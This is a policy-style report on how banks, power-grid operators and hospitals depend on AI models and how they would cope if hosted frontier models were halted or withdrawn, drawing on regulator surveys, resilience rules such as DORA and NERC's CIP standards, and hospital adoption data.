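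Very different situations can produce the same 54 per cent. If a hundred banks each bought from all three of the largest model providers and from two or three smaller ones, the three largest would have about 55 per cent of the relationships. They would have almost the same share if each bank had only one provider and 54 of the banks had chosen one of the three largest. If the biggest provider withdrew all its models, every bank in the first case would have to make some changes, but would already have contracts with several other providers. In the second case, perhaps twenty banks would lose their only provider, and the rest would carry on as before.

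Real firms probably look more like the first group. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 per cent of financial firms use OpenAI as a provider, 57 per cent Google and 35 per cent Anthropic. These shares add up to 168 per cent, so many firms must use at least two of the three. This is somewhat reassuring about the loss of one provider, but it would be more so if each tool could switch between them. A bank may use a different provider's model in each of its coding tool, search engine and chatbot, which leaves it with no backup for any of them.

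Firms also know less about third-party AI than about the systems they develop themselves. According to Lewis Silkin, 77 per cent rely on deep technical understanding for their own systems, and 24 per cent do so for third-party ones. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent of highly material third-party systems rest on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. A contract can require a vendor to give notice before changing a model and to pay compensation if the service fails, but it can't require the vendor to disobey a government order. Compensation also arrives long after the payments the failure disrupted were due.

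Vendors can also change a model without withdrawing it. At its February meeting, the AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private companies set up by the Bank of England, raised concentration and firms' limited control over vendors' model updates (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). After each update, every customer has to check whether its tools still work as expected. Updates may help prepare firms for a halt, because a firm that has practised these checks would approve a replacement model more quickly. A firm that skips the checks may not know how well its current tools work.

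### Exit plans

The regulators asked firms about leaving suppliers as well as using them. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, and that "only a minority had tested exit plans". An exit plan is a documented way to leave a provider without interrupting the service. "A minority" could mean one in twenty or nearly half, but either way most of these arrangements had no tested exit plan.

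This is probably the survey's most worrying result for anyone planning a halt, although it concerns clouds more than models. Moving a bank's systems to another cloud can take years, because the bank has to copy huge amounts of data, rebuild its security controls and retrain its engineers. Changing models is usually much quicker, even with testing, so a bank without a tested exit from its cloud may still be able to change models within days. However, many banks reach their models through their cloud provider. They may be able to choose among several developers' models there without signing a new contract, but they would lose all of them if the cloud failed.

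Most exit plans also assume an orderly departure, in which the bank decides to leave and has months of notice. Since 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England arm that supervises banks and insurers, has expected firms to plan for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier fails suddenly. That is much closer to a withdrawal of AI models, but a stressed exit plan still normally ends with another supplier taking over, so it would help little if all hosted frontier models were shut down.

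Regulators would get better evidence by asking firms, for each critical service that uses a hosted model, when they last ran the service without the model and for how long. Firms could compare that time with their impact tolerances, the longest interruptions they judge acceptable, which they already have to set for important business services. The survey's results on controls suggest that many firms would have little to report. According to DIGIT, 94 per cent of the firms that answered the full survey have firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing (checks for data escaping) or periodic reviews of their systems.

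### Agents with little autonomy

Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent have deployed AI agents and another 14 per cent plan to within a year. Firms could report agents at more than one level of autonomy. DIGIT gives the shares as 80 per cent for agents that support decisions, 46 per cent for agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22 per cent for agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person to approve certain actions. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, have agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little human involvement as they work. At most 9 per cent expect to use agents within the next year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

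These results fit the Financial Stability Board's impression that generative AI plays a small part in critical functions. If agents almost never start payments, halting them would stop almost no payments. The 46 per cent deserve more attention than the 2 per cent, though, because an agent that follows fixed rules can still do a job that nobody else is doing, such as closing routine IT tickets or moving documents between departments. About 48 firms have agents of this kind.

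Autonomy is also a poor measure of dependence. Suppose ten analysts at a bank check customers whom the monitoring software has flagged for possible money laundering. An agent gathers each customer's records and drafts an assessment, and an analyst decides. The agent has no autonomy, and the bank truthfully tells its regulator that it only supports decisions. But the team clears 400 cases a day with the agent and might clear only 60 without it. If the bank lost the agent, 340 cases would pile up every day, and some customers would wait weeks for the bank to unfreeze their money.

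Regulators have good reason to ask about an agent's autonomy, because it affects how much damage the agent can do before anyone steps in. To learn about dependence, they would also need to ask how many cases people handle with the agent and how many they could handle without it.

### Frontier models in cyber defence

Cyber defence differs from most other uses of frontier models because attackers have them too. The Bank of England warned in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. Firms share this concern. DIGIT reports that 57 per cent of respondents rate the current risk of AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80 per cent give the same rating for the next one to three years.

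Attackers have mainly gained speed. Software companies publish patches to close security holes, but a patch also shows where the hole was. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), frontier models help attackers turn a new patch into a working attack within hours, and agents then look for organisations that haven't installed the patch. Once inside a network, the agents collect passwords and try them on many systems at once. Defenders may have to cancel passwords or disconnect systems so fast that they interrupt their own bank's services.

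Banks have started to use the same kind of model to find their weaknesses first. On 2 September 2026 the FCA published a review of what firms had told it about this, and the Bank published a companion article on the tools' design. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) summarises both. They focus on the "harness", meaning the tools, workflows, data and controls around a model. A model alone might suggest that some code is unsafe. A harness gives the model the code to read and a safe place to try an attack, checks whether the attack worked, and passes the result to someone who can fix the problem.

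Firms told the FCA that the value of these systems comes less from the model than from the harness. If they are right, losing a particular model matters less than it seems, because a bank could keep its harness and connect another model. Some firms add software that coordinates several harnesses, which makes them less dependent on one model or vendor early on and makes it easier to swap tools later. But the regulators took up the subject because of what the newest models can do, which suggests that the model also matters a good deal. A useful test would run the same harness with last year's model and with an open-weight one, and count the known weaknesses each misses.

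Firms have to decide how much internal information to show a model, and for cyber defence this can include the source code of critical systems and a list of their unrepaired faults. Some banks may prefer not to send this to an outside company. Running an open-weight model locally would let them keep it in-house and would also protect them if a frontier model were withdrawn, though the results might be weaker.

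The kind of halt matters more for defending banks than for most other uses. A training pause would leave defenders with their current tools and stop attackers from getting better ones from the companies that paused, so it might help the banks on balance. Withdrawing hosted models would hurt defenders immediately. It would also cut off attackers who use the same models through stolen or disguised accounts, but those with open-weight copies could continue, and criminals are less likely than banks to comply with an order that covers local models. This seems to be one of the better arguments against suddenly shutting down all hosted models. It also supports an exemption for defensive work, which governments could write into an order.

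It isn't clear how much banks rely on these tools today. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms expect to use AI in security operations, vulnerability detection and incident response, so some of this use is still planned. The benefit is also limited by how quickly people can fix what the models find. If a bank's engineers can fix 50 faults a month, they gain little from a model that finds 500, and they would still have ten months of repairs to do if the model disappeared.

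### What authorities can require

British financial regulators can ask a bank what it would do without a model even without a special AI law, because firms already have to keep their important services running through disruptions, whatever the cause. Legal 500 reports that the FCA is not yet asking for new powers, and that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2026 that his priority was to use its existing ones fully.

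The most relevant recent text for a halt is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that the regulator has seen in firms. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including whether they rely on a single model. These steps cover most of what a firm would need to prepare for a model's withdrawal. But Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law-firm article, points out that the FCA document creates no new regulatory expectations and that firms may decide what is proportionate for them. The article also advises firms to map their exposure through suppliers that depend on AI. A bank that did so would find some of the language models that inventories tend to miss.

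The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Over time, these reports could show how services cope when a model stops working, and would be much better evidence than firms' own ratings. The Financial Stability Board finalised international sound practices for AI in October 2026, but it depends on national authorities to make them enforceable.

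Regulators have less power over the companies that supply financial firms than over the firms themselves, and the UK created its critical third parties regime to change that. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the financial regulators can then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. The regulators can demand information, require resilience tests and, in serious cases, restrict or stop those services. Designated suppliers must also have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way, whatever the reason. This requirement is the closest thing in British financial regulation to a rule about withdrawals.

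For more than a year the Treasury designated no providers. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised this delay as part of a wider complaint that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA were exposing consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". According to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*, the committee wanted major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year. Its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote that she was not confident the system was prepared for a major AI-related incident. The FCA had told the committee that existing rules gave it "enough regulatory bite". The three authorities' replies became public on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the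 Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, welcomed the inquiry on the Bank's behalf but rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach.

The committee soon got much of what it wanted on cloud providers. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle on 10 July 2026, according to *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a commentary by the technology trade association techUK. PYMNTS noted in *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) that these companies run much of the banks' technology. The list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is a borderline case because it develops frontier models and sells access to them through its cloud business.

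Four days later, the UK government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which calls for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers" under the regime, so more designations may follow. techUK thinks this wording could eventually cover frontier model developers, although the plan doesn't directly imply it. The government has changed since then, but techUK expects the work to continue.

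If a bank uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, regulators can now examine whether Amazon's data centres would survive a power cut, because Amazon is on the present list of supervised suppliers. They have no equivalent power over Anthropic, the company that would withdraw the model in a halt. The bank's tool could therefore fail while all the data centres were working normally.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to document and test their exit plans, including those for hosted models that support critical or important functions. The European supervisory authorities can use firms' registers of contracts, among other information, to designate critical providers. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities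 can inspect these providers and make recommendations to them. If a provider ignores serious risks, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

Designating a frontier developer would let regulators ask how much notice it would give before withdrawing a model, whether it could keep a critical service going while others stopped, and which financial firms use which model. They could also make the developer practise a withdrawal with its biggest customers. But most frontier developers are American, and neither the British nor the European regime gives regulators a way to keep a model running if the US government orders its developer to switch it off. Banks would then have to rely on their own preparations.

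### The American "kill switch" survey

A survey of American bankers by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer doesn't show that these preparations are missing, although the headline of American Banker's article about it, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, suggests that nearly three quarters of banks couldn't switch off their own models in an emergency.

Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 banking professionals in the first half of 2026 and asked in which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared. Of those who answered, 34 per cent chose protocols for kill switches and 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. These add up to 72 per cent, but the answers about reporting do not show whether a bank could turn its models off.

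The 34 per cent is the share of respondents who considered a kill switch the least developed part of their bank's preparations, so the share of banks without one could be higher or lower. A bank may have a good kill switch and still rank it last, while another may have none but be even less prepared to report failures. The respondents were also individuals, and several may have worked at the same bank.

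Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy Thoughtlinks, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan that specifies who has the authority to switch a model off, what triggers the decision, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and customers. He does not consider an off switch a control unless it has been tested in production. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the publication that speed matters because an AI agent can take a bad action and then a thousand more within 20 seconds. He cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after accidentally reactivating an old program.

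Meghji also warned that a bank causes a new operational incident if it takes AI offline in the middle of payments, fraud screening or collections without a fallback. He recommended graduated controls, in which the bank first slows the model down, then restricts what it may do, then requires people to approve its actions, and only then stops it.

A bank that has rehearsed these steps would be much better prepared if a provider withdrew a model, because it would already know who takes over the work and how much they can handle. But it would have less control over the timing. A bank that suspects a fault in its own model can reduce its use over an afternoon while staff take up the cases. If a provider withdraws the model at ten in the morning, the bank has to go straight to the last step and work without it.

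American supervisors have given banks little specific guidance on this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, advises banks to press their vendors for kill switches and reports of failures, and thinks some contracts need to be completely rewritten. Those clauses would help a bank stop a vendor's model, but they would not require the vendor to give notice before stopping it.

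## Electricity: what AI does in grid operations

A power grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. If the frequency drops too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

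Control rooms prevent this with several layers of automation. Controllers at the power stations respond to a change in frequency within seconds. A program called automatic generation control sends small corrections to selected plants every few seconds, and in most American markets a dispatch program recalculates every five minutes how much each plant should produce. The day before, operators and their software decide which plants to start, because large plants can take many hours to warm up. Operators also hold some capacity in reserve and keep simulating the loss of a major line or power station, so that no single failure overloads the rest of the grid.

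These programs mostly solve equations from physics and economics, and their basic methods are decades older than language models. Almost everything that acts on the grid automatically is software of this kind. AI mainly supplies it with forecasts or advises the people who supervise it.

In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki identifies abnormal and emergency conditions as the time when operators most need help. Losing a useful tool would therefore do the most harm in those conditions. He opens with the Texas freeze of February 2021, when demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, above the 67 estimated for an extreme winter. Operators had to order power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

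### Predictive models in service

AI can help with at least seven parts of this work:

| Use | Advises or acts | Where it usually runs | What operators use if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Advises operators and feeds scheduling software | On site or at a forecasting company | A second forecast, similar past days, larger reserves |
| Forecasting battery charge and large flexible customers | Advises | On site | Live measurements and cautious assumptions |
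| Screening equipment for likely failures | Advises maintenance staff | On site or in a cloud | Inspections at fixed intervals |
| Sorting alarms | Advises | On site, mostly in trials | Preset priorities and their own judgement |
| Scheduling maintenance outages and studying their effects | Advises engineers | Engineers' computers or a cloud | The same simulation software, set up by hand |
| Searching procedures | Advises | Office systems, often in a cloud | Manuals and colleagues |
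| Language-model assistants for operators | Advises, or proposes steps for approval | On site, in trials | The existing displays |

Forecasting is the best established of these uses. Many operators buy wind and solar forecasts from specialist companies, so some of this AI runs outside the operators' own systems. It would still keep working if frontier models were halted, because it uses predictive models trained on weather records and measured output.

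The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, cites that paper in describing the industry's adoption of AI as ranging from minimal to full integration. This range is too wide to show much about how any particular control room uses AI.

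ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasts that run around the clock. One predicts how much energy Texas's grid batteries hold, and the other predicts consumption by large flexible customers, such as bitcoin mines, which can cut back when prices rise. Seven fairly simple models, mostly built from decision trees, each make a forecast, and the tool averages the results. A small neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Models like these need far less computing power than a frontier model.

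In a typical week, the forecast for large flexible customers was wrong by an average of 185 megawatts, or 6.6 per cent, rising to 449 megawatts, or 16 per cent, in the early evening. Both sets of figures imply that these customers were using around 2,800 megawatts. If ERCOT lost the forecast, operators could keep enough power stations ready to supply all of these customers, assuming that none would cut back. That would cost money but wouldn't interrupt the supply. On a day with very little spare supply, the same caution might lead operators to declare an unnecessary emergency.

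The models behind these forecasts retrain every morning on the previous ten days of data. Without retraining, the forecasts would probably get worse within weeks as the grid changed. But a pause in training frontier models would not stop this daily retraining.

ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors come from faulty data fed into the dispatch program. For now, ERCOT uses a rule-based program, which is slow and can leave errors undetected for more than six months. If the new tool stopped working after launch, ERCOT could return to the old rules, provided someone had kept them up to date.

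Its list of possible future uses is much longer and includes predicting breakdowns at power stations and tracing unstable power swings to their source. In some cases machine learning would only refine an existing method. For example, ERCOT already uses a conventional program to calculate the grid's inertia (its resistance to sudden changes in frequency), and a machine-learning model could correct the result. Operators would still have the original calculation if they lost the correction.

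Screening equipment for signs of failure is less urgent. A model might detect from sensor readings that a transformer is deteriorating, so that a crew can inspect it. Losing the model for a week would rarely matter. Over a year, the utility might miss some failures unless it went back to regular inspections. Separate protective relays would still disconnect a faulty transformer in a fraction of a second.

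### Language models on trial

A storm can set off more alarms than an operator can read, and Kroposki gives 1,000 an hour as an example. Researchers hope that language models can help sort them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers questions about alarms in plain English. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes a public demonstration site where anyone can try it. aLLarMa can find alarms that keep switching on and off, summarise what is happening at a substation and, since this year, suggest basic actions.

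EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that such models sometimes make up. The claim is probably too strong, because the model still writes the explanation of each alarm. The separation may stop it from inventing an alarm, but it could still explain a real one wrongly.

aLLarMa can run on a laptop with an open-weight model and no internet connection, or in a private cloud with a hosted frontier model. A utility that used the laptop version could keep it even if every hosted model disappeared. One that used a frontier model could switch to the local version, but only if it had already installed and tested it.

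Kroposki describes two similar research tools. eGridGPT combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid, where it can test possible remedies. SEA-IT, an alarm tool, proposes steps such as rerunning a power flow calculation or changing the output of power stations, and the operator approves or rejects them. The laboratory wants this kind of assistant to run on site, or even on a laptop. It also wants more automation in emergencies, so tools that now only advise operators might eventually take some actions themselves.

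Language models may also save engineers time in scheduling outages. Before a utility takes a line out of service for maintenance, engineers simulate whether the remaining lines could handle another failure, which can take hundreds of runs. EPRI's Raphson assistant uses a group of AI agents to set up the simulations, fix simple faults and draft a report. An engineer approves the plan first and reviews the results. Raphson can use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a model on the user's own computer, so it can keep working if one provider is unavailable. If no model were available, the simulation software would still work, but engineers would have to prepare each batch themselves. In 2025, California's grid operator arranged a pilot of a commercial generative tool for outage reports. The tool would spare staff from reading the reports by hand.

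Using AI to search procedures is close to ordinary office work. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from an exchange between system operators, describes custom chatbots that answer employees' questions about company policies and desk procedures. It says researchers were still scoping automated decision support. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, is similarly cautious, predicting that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

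ERCOT lists language models only among its potential uses of AI. It thinks they could eventually advise operators on disconnecting customers in an emergency, but warns that they are trained on little data from the power industry and are poorly adapted to the physics of the grid. ERCOT also considers their reliability limited in critical applications because their answers are probabilistic.

Operators in most North American control rooms would probably notice little if hosted frontier models stopped tomorrow. The evidence is indirect, because research institutes present what they are testing and utilities have security reasons not to publish everything they use.

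### The rules on cloud services

Operators have technical reasons to be careful with language models, but regulation has also kept cloud-hosted ones out of grid operations. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory cybersecurity rules for large power stations, high-voltage lines and the centres that control them. Kroposki's slides summarise their effect as "Currently, no cloud service allowed". ERCOT more cautiously lists a "limited ability to use cloud services" among its obstacles to machine learning.

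The standards don ban utilities from using the cloud. Alrich, a consultant who specialises in the standards, explains in *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that a utility should be able to move systems rated low-impact there without breaking any rule. A handful of low-impact control centres already run in the cloud.

For larger control centres, the problem is that the standards protect devices. A utility has to identify every "programmable electronic device" that could affect the grid within 15 minutes if it failed, stopped working when needed or was misused. It then groups these devices into systems and rates each system's impact as high, medium or low. For high- and medium-impact systems, it must document details such as who can access the devices and which security patches they have.

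A hosted model runs on machines that the utility has never seen, and the provider may move the work between them at any time. The utility is still responsible for the evidence of compliance but cannot collect it. Pawul and Mosher (2024) submitted the official request to change the standards, *Cyber Security*, on behalf of grid operators and a renewable energy company. They say the standards' reliance on physical assets prevents some systems from using the cloud "in a compliant manner". Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities that run monitoring and control systems in the cloud risk breaking many of the requirements.

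Kroposki's summary is therefore nearly right for a large control centre but wrong for a small one. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, reports that some small companies already control their power stations from the cloud and are growing past 1,500 megawatts, where the rating rises to medium. Under the present rules, they might then have to buy their own computers and move the systems back out of the cloud.

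The 15-minute test is one of the few criticality measures that specify a duration. It is strict because a device counts even if an identical spare could take over at once, so it measures how important a device is rather than whether the grid depends on that particular one. It also leaves out tools whose loss would matter only after several hours. A utility can usually get its next-day wind forecast from a cloud service because a late forecast changes nothing on the grid within 15 minutes. Hosted AI can therefore become important in forecasting, planning and maintenance while the real-time control systems remain on site.

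### The revision of 2026

NERC is now trying to accommodate cloud services in its standards. Folkerth, a member of the drafting team who speaks only for himself, says the team spent the first part of 2025 trying to fit these services into the existing standards, but gave up because too many standards would have needed changes. The team now plans a parallel "100-series", which utilities could adopt for one system at a time and would have to use for any system with a cloud component. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the new standards would set objectives, such as restricting access to people who need it, and let each utility choose how to meet them. Utilities would still need evidence from their cloud providers, so their contracts with those providers would be important.

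In March 2026, Folkerth gave September as the target for a first ballot. In July, Buchanan (2026) reported for NERC in *CIP Roadmap* that the project had moved from medium to high priority but was still collecting informal comments, due by 21 August. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's paper, forecast formal comments and voting for later in the year. Morgan Lewis gives the end of 2027 as the goal for completing the standards. After that, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, has to approve them, and utilities normally get time to prepare.

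NERC's work on virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several, suggests how long this could take. That project, numbered 2016-02, began in 2016. Its 11 revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, although utilities may adopt them earlier, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners. The cloud project may move faster because it has high priority, but large control centres could still wait until near the end of the decade for a clear route to hosted models.

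Software vendors are making it harder to stay out of the cloud. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, said that the vast majority of new products from many of its vendors were cloud-based, according to a 2020 FERC notice quoted by Pawul and Mosher. Folkerth adds that on-site intrusion detection software is becoming less capable and more expensive than its cloud equivalents. A utility might therefore move to the cloud for better security and, like the banks described earlier, acquire a hosted language model through a later update.

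The drafting team has to consider some of the dangers, including a "blackstart", when operators restart a grid that has lost all power and might be unable to reach a cloud service. The project request doesn't mention a provider withdrawing the service, though that could fit under the team's broader headings of operational risk and resilience.

### Time limits for losing tools and control centres

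Other NERC standards already require operators to keep working after they lose equipment, and set time limits. The most relevant one, EOP-008, covers the loss of a control centre. Grid operators must have a backup that can take over all essential functions within two hours. Every year they must test the transition and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

Some tasks have shorter time limits. Under TOP-001 and IRO-008, operators must ensure that someone assesses the current state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if another line or power station failed. If the usual program crashes, they must get the assessment another way, for instance from a neighbouring operator. Under BAL-002, the operator responsible for balancing supply and demand generally has 15 minutes to restore the balance after losing a large power station.

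These limits apply whatever causes the loss, so they would also apply if a provider withdrew an AI model. A control room that needed a hosted model for its half-hourly assessment would have to replace it within 30 minutes or break the rule. This gives operators a good reason not to rely on a single tool.

A backup control centre mainly protects against losing a building or its equipment, and it usually runs the same software as the main one. If a tool in that software relied on a hosted model, withdrawing the model would disable the tool at both centres. EOP-008 forbids the two centres from depending on each other for essential functions, but it doesn't expressly forbid them from sharing an outside supplier. The 100-series could close this gap by requiring operators to test the loss of each cloud service they use.

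It also matters whether operators notice that a tool has failed. Before the blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working. The operators didn't realise for more than an hour, and problems on their lines spread into a power cut that affected some 50 million people. Withdrawing an AI model would be less dangerous in this respect if it produced an obvious error message. An alarm assistant that switched to a weaker model without notifying operators could repeat some of the problem.

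### Who counts AI use on the grid

No energy authority seems to run anything like the Bank of England's regular survey of AI in finance. NERC surveyed the industry for its roadmap on the CIP standards, but it asked about security risks. Buchanan reports that NERC received 88 responses, and that respondents ranked attacks on AI tools 18th out of 21 risks and break-ins to cloud systems eighth. The low rank for AI could mean that utilities use little of it, that they consider it well protected, or that they worry more about ransomware. Many respondents also found the list tiring, which makes the lower ranks less reliable.

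NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024) was one of the replies to the US Department of Energy's 2024 request for information on AI and the grid. Such a request collects the views of organisations that choose to respond, so it can't show how many control rooms use a particular tool. The federal risk assessments described earlier don't show this either.

FERC learns about some cases through its audits. RTO Insider's trade news page *CIP-004* reports that FERC staff found continuing problems with utilities' use of cloud services. Audits can reveal that a particular company's use of a cloud service breaks the rules, but they don't provide a count of AI across the grid.

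Europe has slightly more data. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys companies every year on their use of digital technology, including AI, and publishes results for energy suppliers. These figures measure only adoption and cover electricity retailers as well as companies that run control rooms. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on AI in 2025 but doesn't appear to publish regular figures on its use.

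In North America, the revised CIP standards might also produce better information about how far utilities depend on AI. Utilities must already review their lists of high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 months. Alrich reports in *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?* that the core definition in the new draft closely follows the old one but refers to "cyber services or systems" instead of devices. If that wording survives, a utility that adopts the 100-series would have to list any hosted model that could affect the grid within 15 minutes. NERC could then ask every utility how many such models it has, who provides them and how long the control room has worked without them in a test. To cover forecasting, it would have to ask the same questions about tools whose loss would matter within a day.

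## Health care: what hospital surveys show

The United States has a regular national count of AI use in hospitals, but not in the power industry. Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, sends the chief executive of each US hospital a questionnaire about technology to pass to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT. The federal health department helps pay for the survey and analyses the answers. Many of the questions concern AI inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff order tests, prescribe drugs and write notes about each patient.

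### Predictive models in the patient record

In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems, up from 66 per cent in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). The 2024 figure comes from 2,080 hospitals. About half of those surveyed replied, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply. They excluded federal hospitals, such as veterans' hospitals, and those that answered "don't know". They define predictive AI as statistics or machine learning that classifies people or gives them a risk score, which includes formulas much older than the current interest in AI.

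Among hospitals that belong to a larger group, 86 per cent use these models, compared with 37 per cent of independent ones. The share is 96 per cent among hospitals with at least 400 beds and 50 per cent among "critical access" hospitals, which are very small and at least 35 miles from the next hospital. Their patients can't easily go elsewhere if a service fails, so the hospitals where an interruption would be hardest to work around seem less likely to use this kind of AI.

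Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 92 per cent used it to predict the course of inpatients' illnesses or their risk of complications such as sepsis, and 87 per cent used it to identify high-risk outpatients. Use in office work grew fastest. The share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51 to 67 per cent. Fewer hospitals used it to recommend treatments (45 per cent) or to monitor patients' health, for example through wearable devices (33 per cent).

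Chang and colleagues also found that 82 per cent of hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79 per cent had monitored some after installing them. These checks show whether a risk score is accurate, but a hospital would have to switch the score off for a while to learn how well the ward copes without it.

### Generative AI overtakes

Hospitals adopted language models faster than earlier kinds of AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5 per cent of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI in their record systems in 2024 and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year. They expected about half of hospitals to be using it by the end of 2025.

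In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They found that 77 per cent used generative AI and 69 per cent used predictive AI. The 77 per cent includes tools outside the record system, which the 2024 study did not count. Within record systems, 61 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, roughly double the share a year earlier.

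The reported share of hospitals with predictive AI in their record systems fell over the same period, from 71 to 57 per cent, but it's unlikely that many hospitals removed it. Leaving out hospitals that answered "don't know" explains only a little of the fall, because the 2024 share is still about 68 per cent with them included. The change in the question's wording probably explains more. In 2024 the AHA asked about models embedded in the record system or launched from it, and in 2025 it asked separately about models that were integrated and models that were not. Hospitals could easily have counted a tool that opens from the patient's record but runs elsewhere in 2024, then reported it as not integrated in 2025.

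The 2025 survey also gives the first national figures on how hospitals use generative AI. The table lists the most relevant of the 16 uses on the survey form and the share of all hospitals that reported each.

| Use | Category on the form | Hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting visit notes from a recording | Generative | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | Predictive | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | Predictive | 59% |
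| Helping to interpret images | Predictive | 55% |
| Supporting clinical decisions | Either | 54% |
| Simplifying billing | Predictive | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes | Generative | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | Generative | 42% |
| Summarising records for nurses' handovers | Generative | 33% |
| Chatbots for patients | Generative | 32% |
| Writing requests for insurers' approval | Generative | 30% |

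Apart from decision support, most generative uses produce text that someone could write without AI. Nursing handover summaries are riskier than the others, because a nurse who starts a shift with a poor summary may miss something about a patient within the hour.

These figures all measure adoption, so a tool that three doctors are trying out counts the same as one that every clinic uses all day. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that had checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias and after installation were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals that had made only one of these kinds of check. Some early adopters may therefore know less about what their tools contribute.

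### How many hospitals use AI for notes

Automatic note-taking, usually called ambient documentation or an AI scribe, accounts for much of the rise. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, measured adoption using the customer lists of 12 note-taking products sold through Epic's online marketplace, rather than a questionnaire. Of the 2,784 hospitals that use record software from Epic, the largest American vendor, 62.6 per cent had adopted at least one of these products by June 2025.

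This is lower than the 73 per cent in the AHA survey, although Epic's customers generally use more AI than other hospitals. The survey ran until October and included products from outside the marketplace, which may explain the gap. But Yang and Graetz's method could also overstate use, because they counted customers that were still installing a product and counted every hospital in a group that had bought one. Neither source gives the share of visits in which a doctor uses the software.

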